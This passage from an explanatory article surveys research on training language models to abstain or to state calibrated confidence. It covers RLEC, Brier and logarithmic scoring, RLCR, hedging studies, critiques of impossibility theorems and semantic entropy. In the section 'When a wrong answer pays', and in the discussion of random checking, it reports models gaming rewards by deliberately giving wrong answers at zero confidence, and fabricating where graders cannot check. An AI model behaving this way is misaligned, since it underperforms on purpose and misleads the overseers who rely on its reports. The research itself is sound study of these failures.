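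Their method, RLEC, drops the division and only subtracts the average. In the group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, the advantages are now ±0.5 with a penalty of 1 and ±4.5 with a penalty of 9, so the model can learn that the error with the larger penalty is more serious.

The penalty is 9 for a target of 90% but 99 for a target of 99%, so a few questions with high targets could outweigh all the others and make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where t is the target. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because the rewards keep the same proportions. During training, b rises steadily from 0, which leaves the full penalty in place, to 1, where a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. Keeping b at 0 throughout made the abstention rate fluctuate sharply, and keeping it at 1 meant the target had almost no effect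 on the model's behaviour.

They trained Qwen3 4B on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. TruthRL and the earlier failed method hardly responded to the target. RLEC also stopped responding to it when they put the division back, which is good evidence that the division had caused the earlier method's failure.

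The training had little effect on the model's ability to answer. When it had to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only for accuracy. He and colleagues also tried targets one percentage point apart on difficult mathematics problems. Abstention rose fairly smoothly with the target, even at targets up to 95%, above the highest used in training. They ran each training setup only once, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

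The model still missed the highest stated target, reaching 81% accuracy instead of 90%. Its results were much worse on questions that depend on remembered facts. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, its accuracy was an average of 38 percentage points below the target. Its average score was below zero on both that test and AA-Omniscience. A version with 30 billion parameters had the same problem on both tests.

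He and colleagues point out that confidence targets have less room to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones when a model lacks the facts. But the 4B model, which got fewer than 5% of the SimpleQA questions right when it answered them all, could still have met a high target by declining nearly all of them. One possible reason it didn't is that its training questions were either mathematics problems or came with passages to read, so it had little practice at noticing when its memory contained no answer.

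## Penalties that grow with stated confidence

A reward for abstaining teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below a threshold, and in some experiments the model ended up refusing everything. Another approach has the model answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right. The penalty for a wrong answer grows with that stated probability. A model loses nearly a full point for inventing a birthday with 95% confidence, but almost nothing for giving the same birthday with 1% confidence.

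The grader needs only the correct answer and the model's stated confidence, so, as with a flat penalty, it doesn't have to find out which answers were guesses. The formula determines whether the model has any incentive to state its confidence honestly.

### Rules that reward an honest report

As before, p is the model's probability of being right. Let c be the confidence it states, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A scoring rule turns c and y into a score. The rule is proper if no value of c gives a better average score than c = p, and strictly proper if every other value gives a worse one.

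Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty is the distance between c and y, the average penalty is p + (1 − 2p)c. A model that is 70% likely to be right then does best by claiming 100% confidence, and one that is 30% likely to be right by claiming 0%.

The Brier rule, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, squares the distance. The average penalty becomes

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

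The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p, so the average penalty is lowest when c equals p. Under this rule, a model that is 70% likely to be right has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence and 0.30 if it states 100%.

The logarithmic rule gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average score is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and its slope is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the score peaks at c = p. The logarithmic rule differs most from the Brier rule for answers that are confident and wrong. An error stated at 99.9% confidence loses almost 1 point under the Brier rule and 6.9 under the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no upper limit.

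### Adding a point for being right

Used alone, either rule has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a right answer to the Brier rule. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

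y − (c − y)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.0975 | −0.0025 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². A model that reports its confidence honestly sets c equal to p and averages p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. If p is 0.01, the model averages 0.0001 by stating 1% confidence and about −0.88 by stating 95%.

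Wu and colleagues derived this reward by averaging the flat-penalty reward over every possible answering threshold. Suppose a grader picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and treats the model as answering whenever its stated confidence c is above t. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one −c²/2, which is half the RLCR reward. A model that states 95% is in effect agreeing to answer at every threshold up to 95%, including those where mistakes are penalised very heavily.

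### Open guesses and bluffs

The rule penalises guesses that a model presents as near-certain, but hardly penalises those it openly labels as guesses. A model that invents a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, loses about 0.9 points on average if it states 95% confidence and nothing if it states 0.3%. This comes close to penalising fabrication itself, because the model loses points for false certainty. It can still give someone ten possible reasons for a failed experiment, with a low confidence stated for each.

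Unlike a penalty based on a separate measurement of confidence, the rule also gives the model no reason to hide its doubt, because overstating confidence lowers the average reward. But the rule doesn't stop a model from guessing. Since p² is never negative, answering always earns an average reward at least as high as not answering, and someone else has to decide what to do with an answer that is 1% likely to be right.

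A single score can't separate an honest error from a bluff. If both come with a stated 95%, both lose 0.9025 points. The difference appears only over many answers:

| 100 answers | Expected number right | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 95% likely to be right, stated as 95% | 95 | 90.25 |
| 1% likely to be right, stated as 95% | 1 | −88.35 |
| 1% likely to be right, stated as 1% | 1 | 0.01 |

The model loses 4.5 points in total for the five honest errors in the first row. It can't avoid that loss by hedging, because stating 90% throughout would lower its total to 90.00. This scoring is good enough for training, which uses many thousands of answers, but someone investigating one wrong answer can't tell from its score whether it was an honest error or a confident fabrication.

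The last calculation also shows a weakness in the rule, which strongly discourages bluffs but only weakly discourages slight overconfidence. Stating a confidence that is five points off adds only 0.0025 to the penalty per answer.

### Experiments with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO but left out its division by the spread of the rewards, a step that can erase the difference between mild and harsh penalties. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

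The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining information from two passages. Each question came with eight passages. The researchers had removed one of the two relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also trained a separate version on mathematics problems.

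They used two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers, grouped by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
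| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar question sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar question sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics (separate version) | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics (separate version) | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The model trained only for correctness gave high confidence scores to nearly all its answers, and the scores did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training with RLCR made the scores informative with almost no loss of accuracy, but on unfamiliar questions they were still off by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers sampled several answers to such a question, the scores for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

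Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the model rewarded only for correctness was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this analysis. A model that received half a point for abstaining during training had an error of 0.31 when told to answer every question and state its confidence.

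Calibration error can also be low for a model whose stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, all the models were right about 90% of the time. The correctness-only model stated 85–100% confidence there, as it did everywhere, so it looked well calibrated.

### Fixing the answer first

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole in a different way. Llama 3 8B answered trivia questions, then stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Training treated the answers as fixed and adjusted only the confidence step, with a reward based on the logarithmic rule. (Confidence, as a probability, was capped just short of 0 and 1, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.) The model can't gain by answering badly on purpose, because the reward never affects how it answers.

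On TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions that weren't part of the training, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error didn't improve (0.28 to 0.29), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The improvement therefore carries over only partly to new subjects, much as with RLCR.

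Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to state their confidence accurately, without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, their program reads the probability the model gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its next token. The loss is the sum of the Brier penalties for those numbers, each weighted by its probability. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training on HotpotQA reduced the average calibration error across five question sets from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B.

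### Later tests

Models rarely state low confidence before this training begins, which makes the training harder. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three recent models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so a model that never says 10% can't learn that 10% would have scored better, just as models that never abstained couldn't learn to abstain. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes on each number in proportion to how often the model already states it.

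After Qwen3 8B was trained with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had mostly moved between a few high confidence values until the average improved.

Their remedy is to train the model by imitation before reinforcement learning, using examples that cover the whole range of confidence evenly. The confidence given in each example is halfway between the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the result of that attempt (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by about two percentage points.

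Researchers disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated RLCR training on three models using mathematics problems. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Qwen3 8B, 2 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 7 points for a Llama model. Qwen2.5's calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.22. The original mathematics experiment had a similar drop but reached 0.10, less than half the error that remained here.

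Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They show that if a model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, the adjustments that improve accuracy partly oppose those that improve calibration. This doesn't contradict the formula for RLCR, which describes the best policy, not the training steps that lead to it. Their method rewards the reasoning for correctness and, separately, the confidence number for calibration. They report accuracy 4.3% above RLCR's on five mathematics benchmarks.

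In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, RLCR was slightly more accurate on mathematics than both this method and training for correctness alone. Each of these teams compared RLCR with its own method, and all the models were small, so the size of any loss in accuracy is still unclear.

### When a wrong answer pays

Doubling the confidence part of the RLCR reward to penalise bluffing more heavily reopens the loophole. At stated confidence c, a right answer now earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c². An honest model, which states its true chance p of being right, therefore averages p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. Even when its best answer has a 40% chance of being right, the model does better by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which scores zero.

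Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which combinations allow this. They consider only proper rules, under which the model gains nothing by misstating its confidence in a given answer. Any gain comes from choosing a worse answer and accurately reporting low confidence in it.

Under such a rule, an honest model's average reward rises with p only where a right answer scores more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. As confidence rises, right answers score more and wrong ones score less, so the gap is smallest near zero confidence and only needs checking there. If a right answer stated at almost 0% confidence scores at least as much as a wrong one, the model never gains by answering badly.

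| Reward | If right | If wrong | Does giving up pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier rule alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | Yes, unless the model is certain |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | No |
| RLCR with the confidence part doubled | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | Yes, if p is below 50% |
| Logarithmic rule plus 1 for a right answer | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | Yes, if p is below about 65% |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | No |

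RLCR gives the Brier part as much weight as it safely can. Right and wrong answers both score zero at 0% confidence, so any more weight would let some wrong answers score higher than right ones. A fixed bonus for right answers can't fully prevent this under the logarithmic rule, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 0%. The logarithmic rule becomes safe if the model can't state extremely low confidence and the logarithmic part has a small enough weight.

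Damani and colleagues had already seen the problem in a toy task. A model was shown up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with the logarithmic rule plus a point for a correct prediction, it learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. With RLCR, it kept predicting and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic version didn't learn to do this, though it was slightly less accurate than with RLCR.

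Tan and colleagues showed that it can happen with ordinary questions too. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed. Its accuracy there was as follows:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the confidence part doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
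| Logarithmic rule plus 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the confidence part of the reward made the model lose about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which fits the prediction that it gives up where p is low. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same reward cut accuracy to almost zero. Accuracy barely changed on an easier mathematics set and on ordinary HotpotQA questions, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

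The Brier-log hybrid is a safer way to penalise bluffs heavily, because a model never gains by failing deliberately. A wrong answer loses about 2 points when stated at 95% confidence and 3.6 at 99%. The hybrid also penalises overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount, whereas RLCR penalises both equally. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards with this asymmetry produced less overconfident models. On the difficult mathematics set, however, the model trained with the hybrid got only 33% of the easiest group right, compared with 53% for the model rewarded for correctness alone. In theory the hybrid gives a model no reason to fail, but training isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

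### From a number to a sentence

In these experiments, the confidence is a number in a separate field after the answer. If a product shows only the answer, a user who asks for Kalai's birthday still sees "15 June" presented as fact, even if the stated confidence was 0.3%.

Che and colleagues suggest the simplest solution, which is to apply a cut-off after training. Developers can then choose a different cut-off for each product without retraining the model. This dependence on an outside rule is a drawback according to He and colleagues, who therefore train the model to make the decision itself. A cut-off also discards guesses that a user might have welcomed if they were labelled as guesses.

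The alternative is to put the number into words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a table based on a review of how people interpret 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a simple average for each phrase, but says this isn't ideal because people read the same hedge quite differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives each phrase a spread of confidence values. Even a model whose numbers are perfectly calibrated can mislead a reader who takes "probably" to mean 90% when the table puts it at 70%.

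Developers can also score confidence words by giving each one a fixed value, such as 10% for "low", 50% for "medium" and 90% for "high". Under the Brier rule, the best choice is the label closest to p, the probability that the answer is right. Using that label instead of stating p exactly adds at most 0.04 points to the average penalty, while calling a 1% guess "high" adds about 0.79. Three labels are enough to penalise bluffing heavily, though they can't separate an answer that is 75% likely to be right from one that is 95% likely.

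Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR in both formats, labels and percentages. On mathematics, labels separated right answers from wrong ones less well than percentages did, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.82. On other subjects, labels also had a lower AUROC but a smaller calibration error, 0.24 against 0.33. Some of what a model learns from numbers carries over to words. Li and colleagues trained models on percentages only, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low". The models still ranked their answers better than the tested alternatives did, though slightly less well than with percentages.

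A long answer needs more than one confidence score. A citation may have a real author and an invented title, and a reader who sees only "40% confident" can't tell which part to check. Wu and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence score for each step of a mathematical solution. They proposed highlighting the doubtful steps on screen, because deleting them would leave a solution that no longer made sense. Nobody had marked the individual steps as right or wrong, so the model had to learn the scores from whether the final answer was correct.

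## What the wording of an answer reveals

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score, so readers have only the wording to judge by. An invented date such as "15 June" can read exactly like one copied from a misprinted biography. Wording can help tell them apart only if models tend to phrase guesses differently, for instance with "I think" or "perhaps", or if they express uncertainty when asked.

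### Questions with the subject removed

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their wording when a question lacks information they need. They asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with the subject removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" To answer that, a model has to pick a chief, so its answer is at least partly a guess.

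| | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Share of right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Share of wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

About a third of the responses to the shortened questions were requests for clarification, whose wording showed that something was missing. The other 471 responses were answers, and only 27 of them (5.7%) named the assumed subject or mentioned that one was missing. Wrong answers included a hedge slightly more often when the subject was missing, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

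Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers and 88.9% of right ones had no hedge, so hedging doesn't help a reader much in telling them apart. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, either both have a hedge or neither does about 70% of the time. The AUROC was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses before they scored any answers, but they added the comparison between the two kinds of wrong answer later. The models got 48% of their answers right when the question lacked its subject, so many of these guesses had decent odds, and some of the wrong answers to full questions must have been guesses too. Both facts would shrink any difference in hedging between guesses and honest errors. The study is therefore better evidence that models don't flag missing information than that they phrase fabrications and honest errors the same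 way.

The models were also fairly small, none was proprietary, and they ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

The clarification figure depends on a late correction. The two raters had agreed closely, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. An AI-assisted review relabelled 247 replies as abstentions, including 238 of the 239 abstentions on the shortened questions. The correction seems right, and Sadi and colleagues published every changed label.

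### When models do hedge

Hedges are informative when models use them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compared the hedges that two models wrote with the accuracy of the claims they made from their own knowledge. When a Qwen model wrote that it was confident, it was right 79.9% of the time. With "I believe" or "likely" it was right 41.7% of the time, and with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. But 67% of its answers had no such phrase, and it got 58.7% of those right, so a reader learns very little from a plain statement.

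The choice of hedge matters less than whether there is one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, considered whether a model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many didn't contradict it. They averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase.

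Within a question set, the averages for different phrases were close together, with a standard deviation of only 8–29% of their mean, depending on the model. The phrases' meanings also shifted between tasks. A phrase's average on one question set differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08–0.16 on new questions from the same set, but by 0.12–0.29 on a different set.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

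Programs that look for verbal signs of doubt have the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues compared detection methods and found that those relying on verbal signals were best at catching answers that expressed uncertainty and worst at catching confabulations. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count an error as a confabulation only if the model never expresses doubt about it. But as developers teach models to voice their doubts, a larger share of the remaining errors will have no verbal sign to find. When the models had permission to say "I don't know", seven detectors based on various measures of uncertainty missed an average of half the remaining confabulations.

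### What readers go by

People tend to trust the wrong features of an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, according to UC Irvine (2025), the university of lead researcher Mark Steyvers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators got worse at spotting errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. That paper also cites evidence that people trust longer answers more, even when those answers are less accurate.

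Length may be a warning sign of fabrication. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) found that fabrications tended to be wordier than factual answers. Length alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.63, and no combination of textual features tried in the study scored above 0.70. A grading program could use such features, but if training penalised long answers, a model could learn to write shorter fabrications.

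### Asking the model how sure it is

Mason and Anand also asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers. The questions ranged from common facts, such as the capital of France, to plausible inventions, such as a made-up syndrome or a conference talk that never happened. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which means the models generally reported more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers.

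If this were true of every model, readers could reverse the confidence reports and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, far better than they could get from hedges. It would also undercut Mason and Anand's view that text carries no reliable sign of fabrication. But the finding needs more support. There are few details of how the confidence reports were collected, and it is odd that the models were only moderately confident about facts as familiar as France's capital.

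Other studies of small models found that reported confidence was inflated rather than reversed. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and the models sometimes gave no usable figure. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of accuracy, so it was little use for telling answers apart.

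Some larger models report more confidence when they are wrong than when they are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the unusual task of identifying a teenager's writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, but only slightly (a correlation of 0.12).

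On more conventional questions, a model's reported confidence tends to be a weak indicator of whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight larger models on four benchmarks. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give that answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Reported confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77. It predicted the model's later decision better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

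A model that abstains when its confidence is low would also produce a gap like this. To rule that out, Kumaran removed the part of reported confidence that the probabilities of the answer tokens could explain. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, but no longer predicted whether the answer was right. A confidence report seems to reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which is related to its chance of being right but distinct from it.

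Some results are much more encouraging. In 2022, *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know* reported that larger models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were true. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent models on 99 trivia questions and reported AUROCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5.

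These figures rest on only nine errors by one model and eight by the other. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong. Such mistakes matter a lot here because a correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. They also found that rewording the confidence question moved 4–9% of answers across an 80% cut-off. In a separate test with short biographies, DeepSeek's average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that it contradicted, both high enough that a reader would probably have believed the claims.

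| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | Four small models | Real facts and inventions | 0.28–0.36 |
| Kumaran | Eight larger models | Four benchmarks, mostly difficult | 0.51–0.77 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 0.94–0.96 |

The models and questions differ too much for the table to show which factor matters most. One likely factor is whether a model has any sign that it lacks information. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Flash questions that depended on definitions it hadn't seen. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.62 overall, but 0.46 when the undefined term was a common word with a new meaning. A familiar word gives no sign that a definition is missing. If the model relies on the usual meaning and gets the answer wrong, that is closer to an honest error than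 to a guess, and we would expect its confidence to be high.

For the same reason, even a perfectly candid model wouldn't reach an AUROC of 1, because its honest errors would come with high confidence. If its chances of being right were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and it reported each one exactly, its AUROC would be about 0.83. A middling score can therefore mean that the model reports its confidence poorly or that many of its errors are honest. None of these studies separates the two, though the experiments with scoring rules showed that training can make confidence reports more accurate.

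### Dr. Yamamoto's study

Mason and Anand use two theorems to argue that the problem lies in relying on text, and that larger models or better training won't solve it. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" If the study exists, the honest reply is to state its conclusion. If there is no such researcher or study, the honest reply is to abstain.

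Their "representational" theorem has three premises:

1. The model's reply depends only on the question, so the probability of each possible reply is the same in both worlds.
2. The question has an answer in world A but not in world B.
3. An honest model gives the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε in world A, and abstains with a probability of at least 1 − ε in world B. The tolerated failure rate, ε, is below a half.

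With ε at 10%, the model would have to give the correct answer at least 90% of the time and abstain at least 90% of the time. These add up to at least 180%, so no such model can exist.

The proof is valid, but it covers anyone who sees only the question, including a librarian who answers from memory. Librarians can still do well because their memories come from the actual world, where they may have come across Yamamoto's study if it exists.

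The same is true of language models. In world A, the training text may include the study or papers that cite it, whereas in world B it can't. Training would then produce different models, which would give different replies to the same question. The first premise doesn't account for this evidence. It holds only if the training text would be the same in both worlds, perhaps because the study was too obscure to be included.

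In that case, the sensible reply is to abstain in both worlds. Under the third premise, abstaining in world A is dishonest, so an honest model would have to know every answer that exists. The premise also doesn't allow for a reply such as "I don't know of that study, and it may not exist".

The proof doesn't involve a reader, so it can't show what a reader could learn from the wording. Mason and Anand write that the result holds even for a system that looks things up, provided it outputs only text. But a search can make the reply depend on whether the study exists, as they accept when they discuss such systems.

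### A grader that can't afford to check

The "learnability" theorem lets the model consult documents and asks whether training could teach it to use them honestly. It has four premises:

1. The grader has a fixed budget for checking each answer.
2. Some plausible answer about Yamamoto's study costs more than that to check in either world.
3. The grader therefore sees the same thing in both worlds, namely the question, the answer and no result from a check.
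4. The reward depends only on what the grader sees, and so does the adjustment that training makes to the model.

The answer then earns the same reward whether it is true or invented. Mason and Anand conclude that no training method can teach the model to give the answer in world A and abstain in world B. More graders wouldn't help if each saw only what the previous one passed on.

The danger is real, since a grader that rewards plausible answers without checking them will reward fabrications too. But the conclusion is too strong, because a model doesn't learn about each answer separately. If training penalises it for inventing studies in cases the grader can check, it may learn to abstain whenever its documents don't mention the study in question, including in cases the grader can't check. The computer-checked part of the proof shows only that training makes identical adjustments in the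 two worlds. Mason and Anand acknowledge that the step from there to "can't learn" is informal.

The theorem also covers only supervision after deployment, when a grader has to judge answers quickly and with few resources. During training, people can spend much longer on each example and choose questions whose answers they already know. This is a strange restriction for a theorem about learning, and it excludes most training experiments with error penalties, because those used questions with known answers.

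### Checking a random sample

The second premise assumes a separate budget for each answer. A developer could instead spend the same total on checking a few answers thoroughly, chosen at random. Suppose the grader checks a share s of the answers. Checked answers earn the usual 1 or −λ points, while unchecked answers and abstentions earn 0. With p again as the probability of being right, answering earns on average

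s × [p − λ(1 − p)]

The share s affects the size of this average but not whether it is above zero. With a penalty of 3, the model should still answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, whether the grader checks every answer or one in a hundred. With fewer checks, the model learns more slowly.

The result changes if unchecked answers earn a point for sounding plausible, as they might when users give the ratings. The answering threshold then becomes

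1 − 1/[s(1 + λ)]

If the grader checks only 10% of answers and rewards the rest as if they were correct, a penalty of 3 puts the confidence threshold for answering below zero, so even an answer that is certain to be wrong has a positive expected reward. Restoring the 75% threshold would require a penalty of 39. Giving unchecked answers no reward is much simpler.

Random checks therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion, but only if someone can establish the truth with a practical amount of effort and the model can't predict which answers the grader will check. If the grader checked only questions that were easy to verify, a model could learn to be careful about capital cities and still invent studies by Dr. Yamamoto. Random checks also don't help with claims that nobody can verify.

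Mason and Anand rely on partial checking themselves. They note that a grader with a limited budget may have to sample when answers contain many claims. In their main experiment, they checked between 10% and 30% of 800 answers and replaced the fabrications they found with abstentions. Without checks, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable. Using length to choose which answers to check raised this to 79.2% when they checked 10% and 87.6% when they checked 30%. Choosing by the model's token probabilities did a few points better. If every error found counts as fixed, random checks would have reached about 78.2% and 83.1%. Length added only about 1 point at the smaller budget and 4.5 at the larger one, and the rest of the improvement came from the checking itself.

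## What repeated answers and token probabilities reveal

Asking a question again can often show whether an answer was a guess. When Kalai and colleagues repeatedly asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, they got three different dates. A model that had learned a date, right or wrong, would have tended to repeat it.

Different answers to a repeated question suggest that the model is guessing, while consistent answers suggest a stored belief, true or false. Self-consistency checks rely on this, including the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA. Some cases fall in between. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. If the model was equally likely to give either answer, two answers would agree half the time, even though both would be wrong.

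### Measuring the spread of meanings

"Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning, so simply counting distinct answers overstates a model's doubt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the spread of meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, with enough randomness that they can differ.
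2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together only if each implies the other.
3. Find each group's share of the probability, P(c), and compute the entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities. A simpler version counts the answers in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well. In the simpler version, the three birthdays form three groups with a third of the answers each, so the entropy is −3 × ⅓ × ln ⅓, or 1.10.

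| Sampled answers | Share of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Three different birthdays | ⅓ each | 1.10 |
| Ten different birthdays | 0.1 each | 2.30 |
| "1977" nine times, "1980" once | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 |
| "Paris" ten times, in various wordings | 1 | 0 |

A small sample is enough to spot a wild guess. If a model picks birthdays at random from 365 dates, ten answers will all be different 88% of the time. Milder uncertainty is easier to miss. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, five samples will all match about a third of the time, and the entropy measured from them will then be zero.

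### The original results

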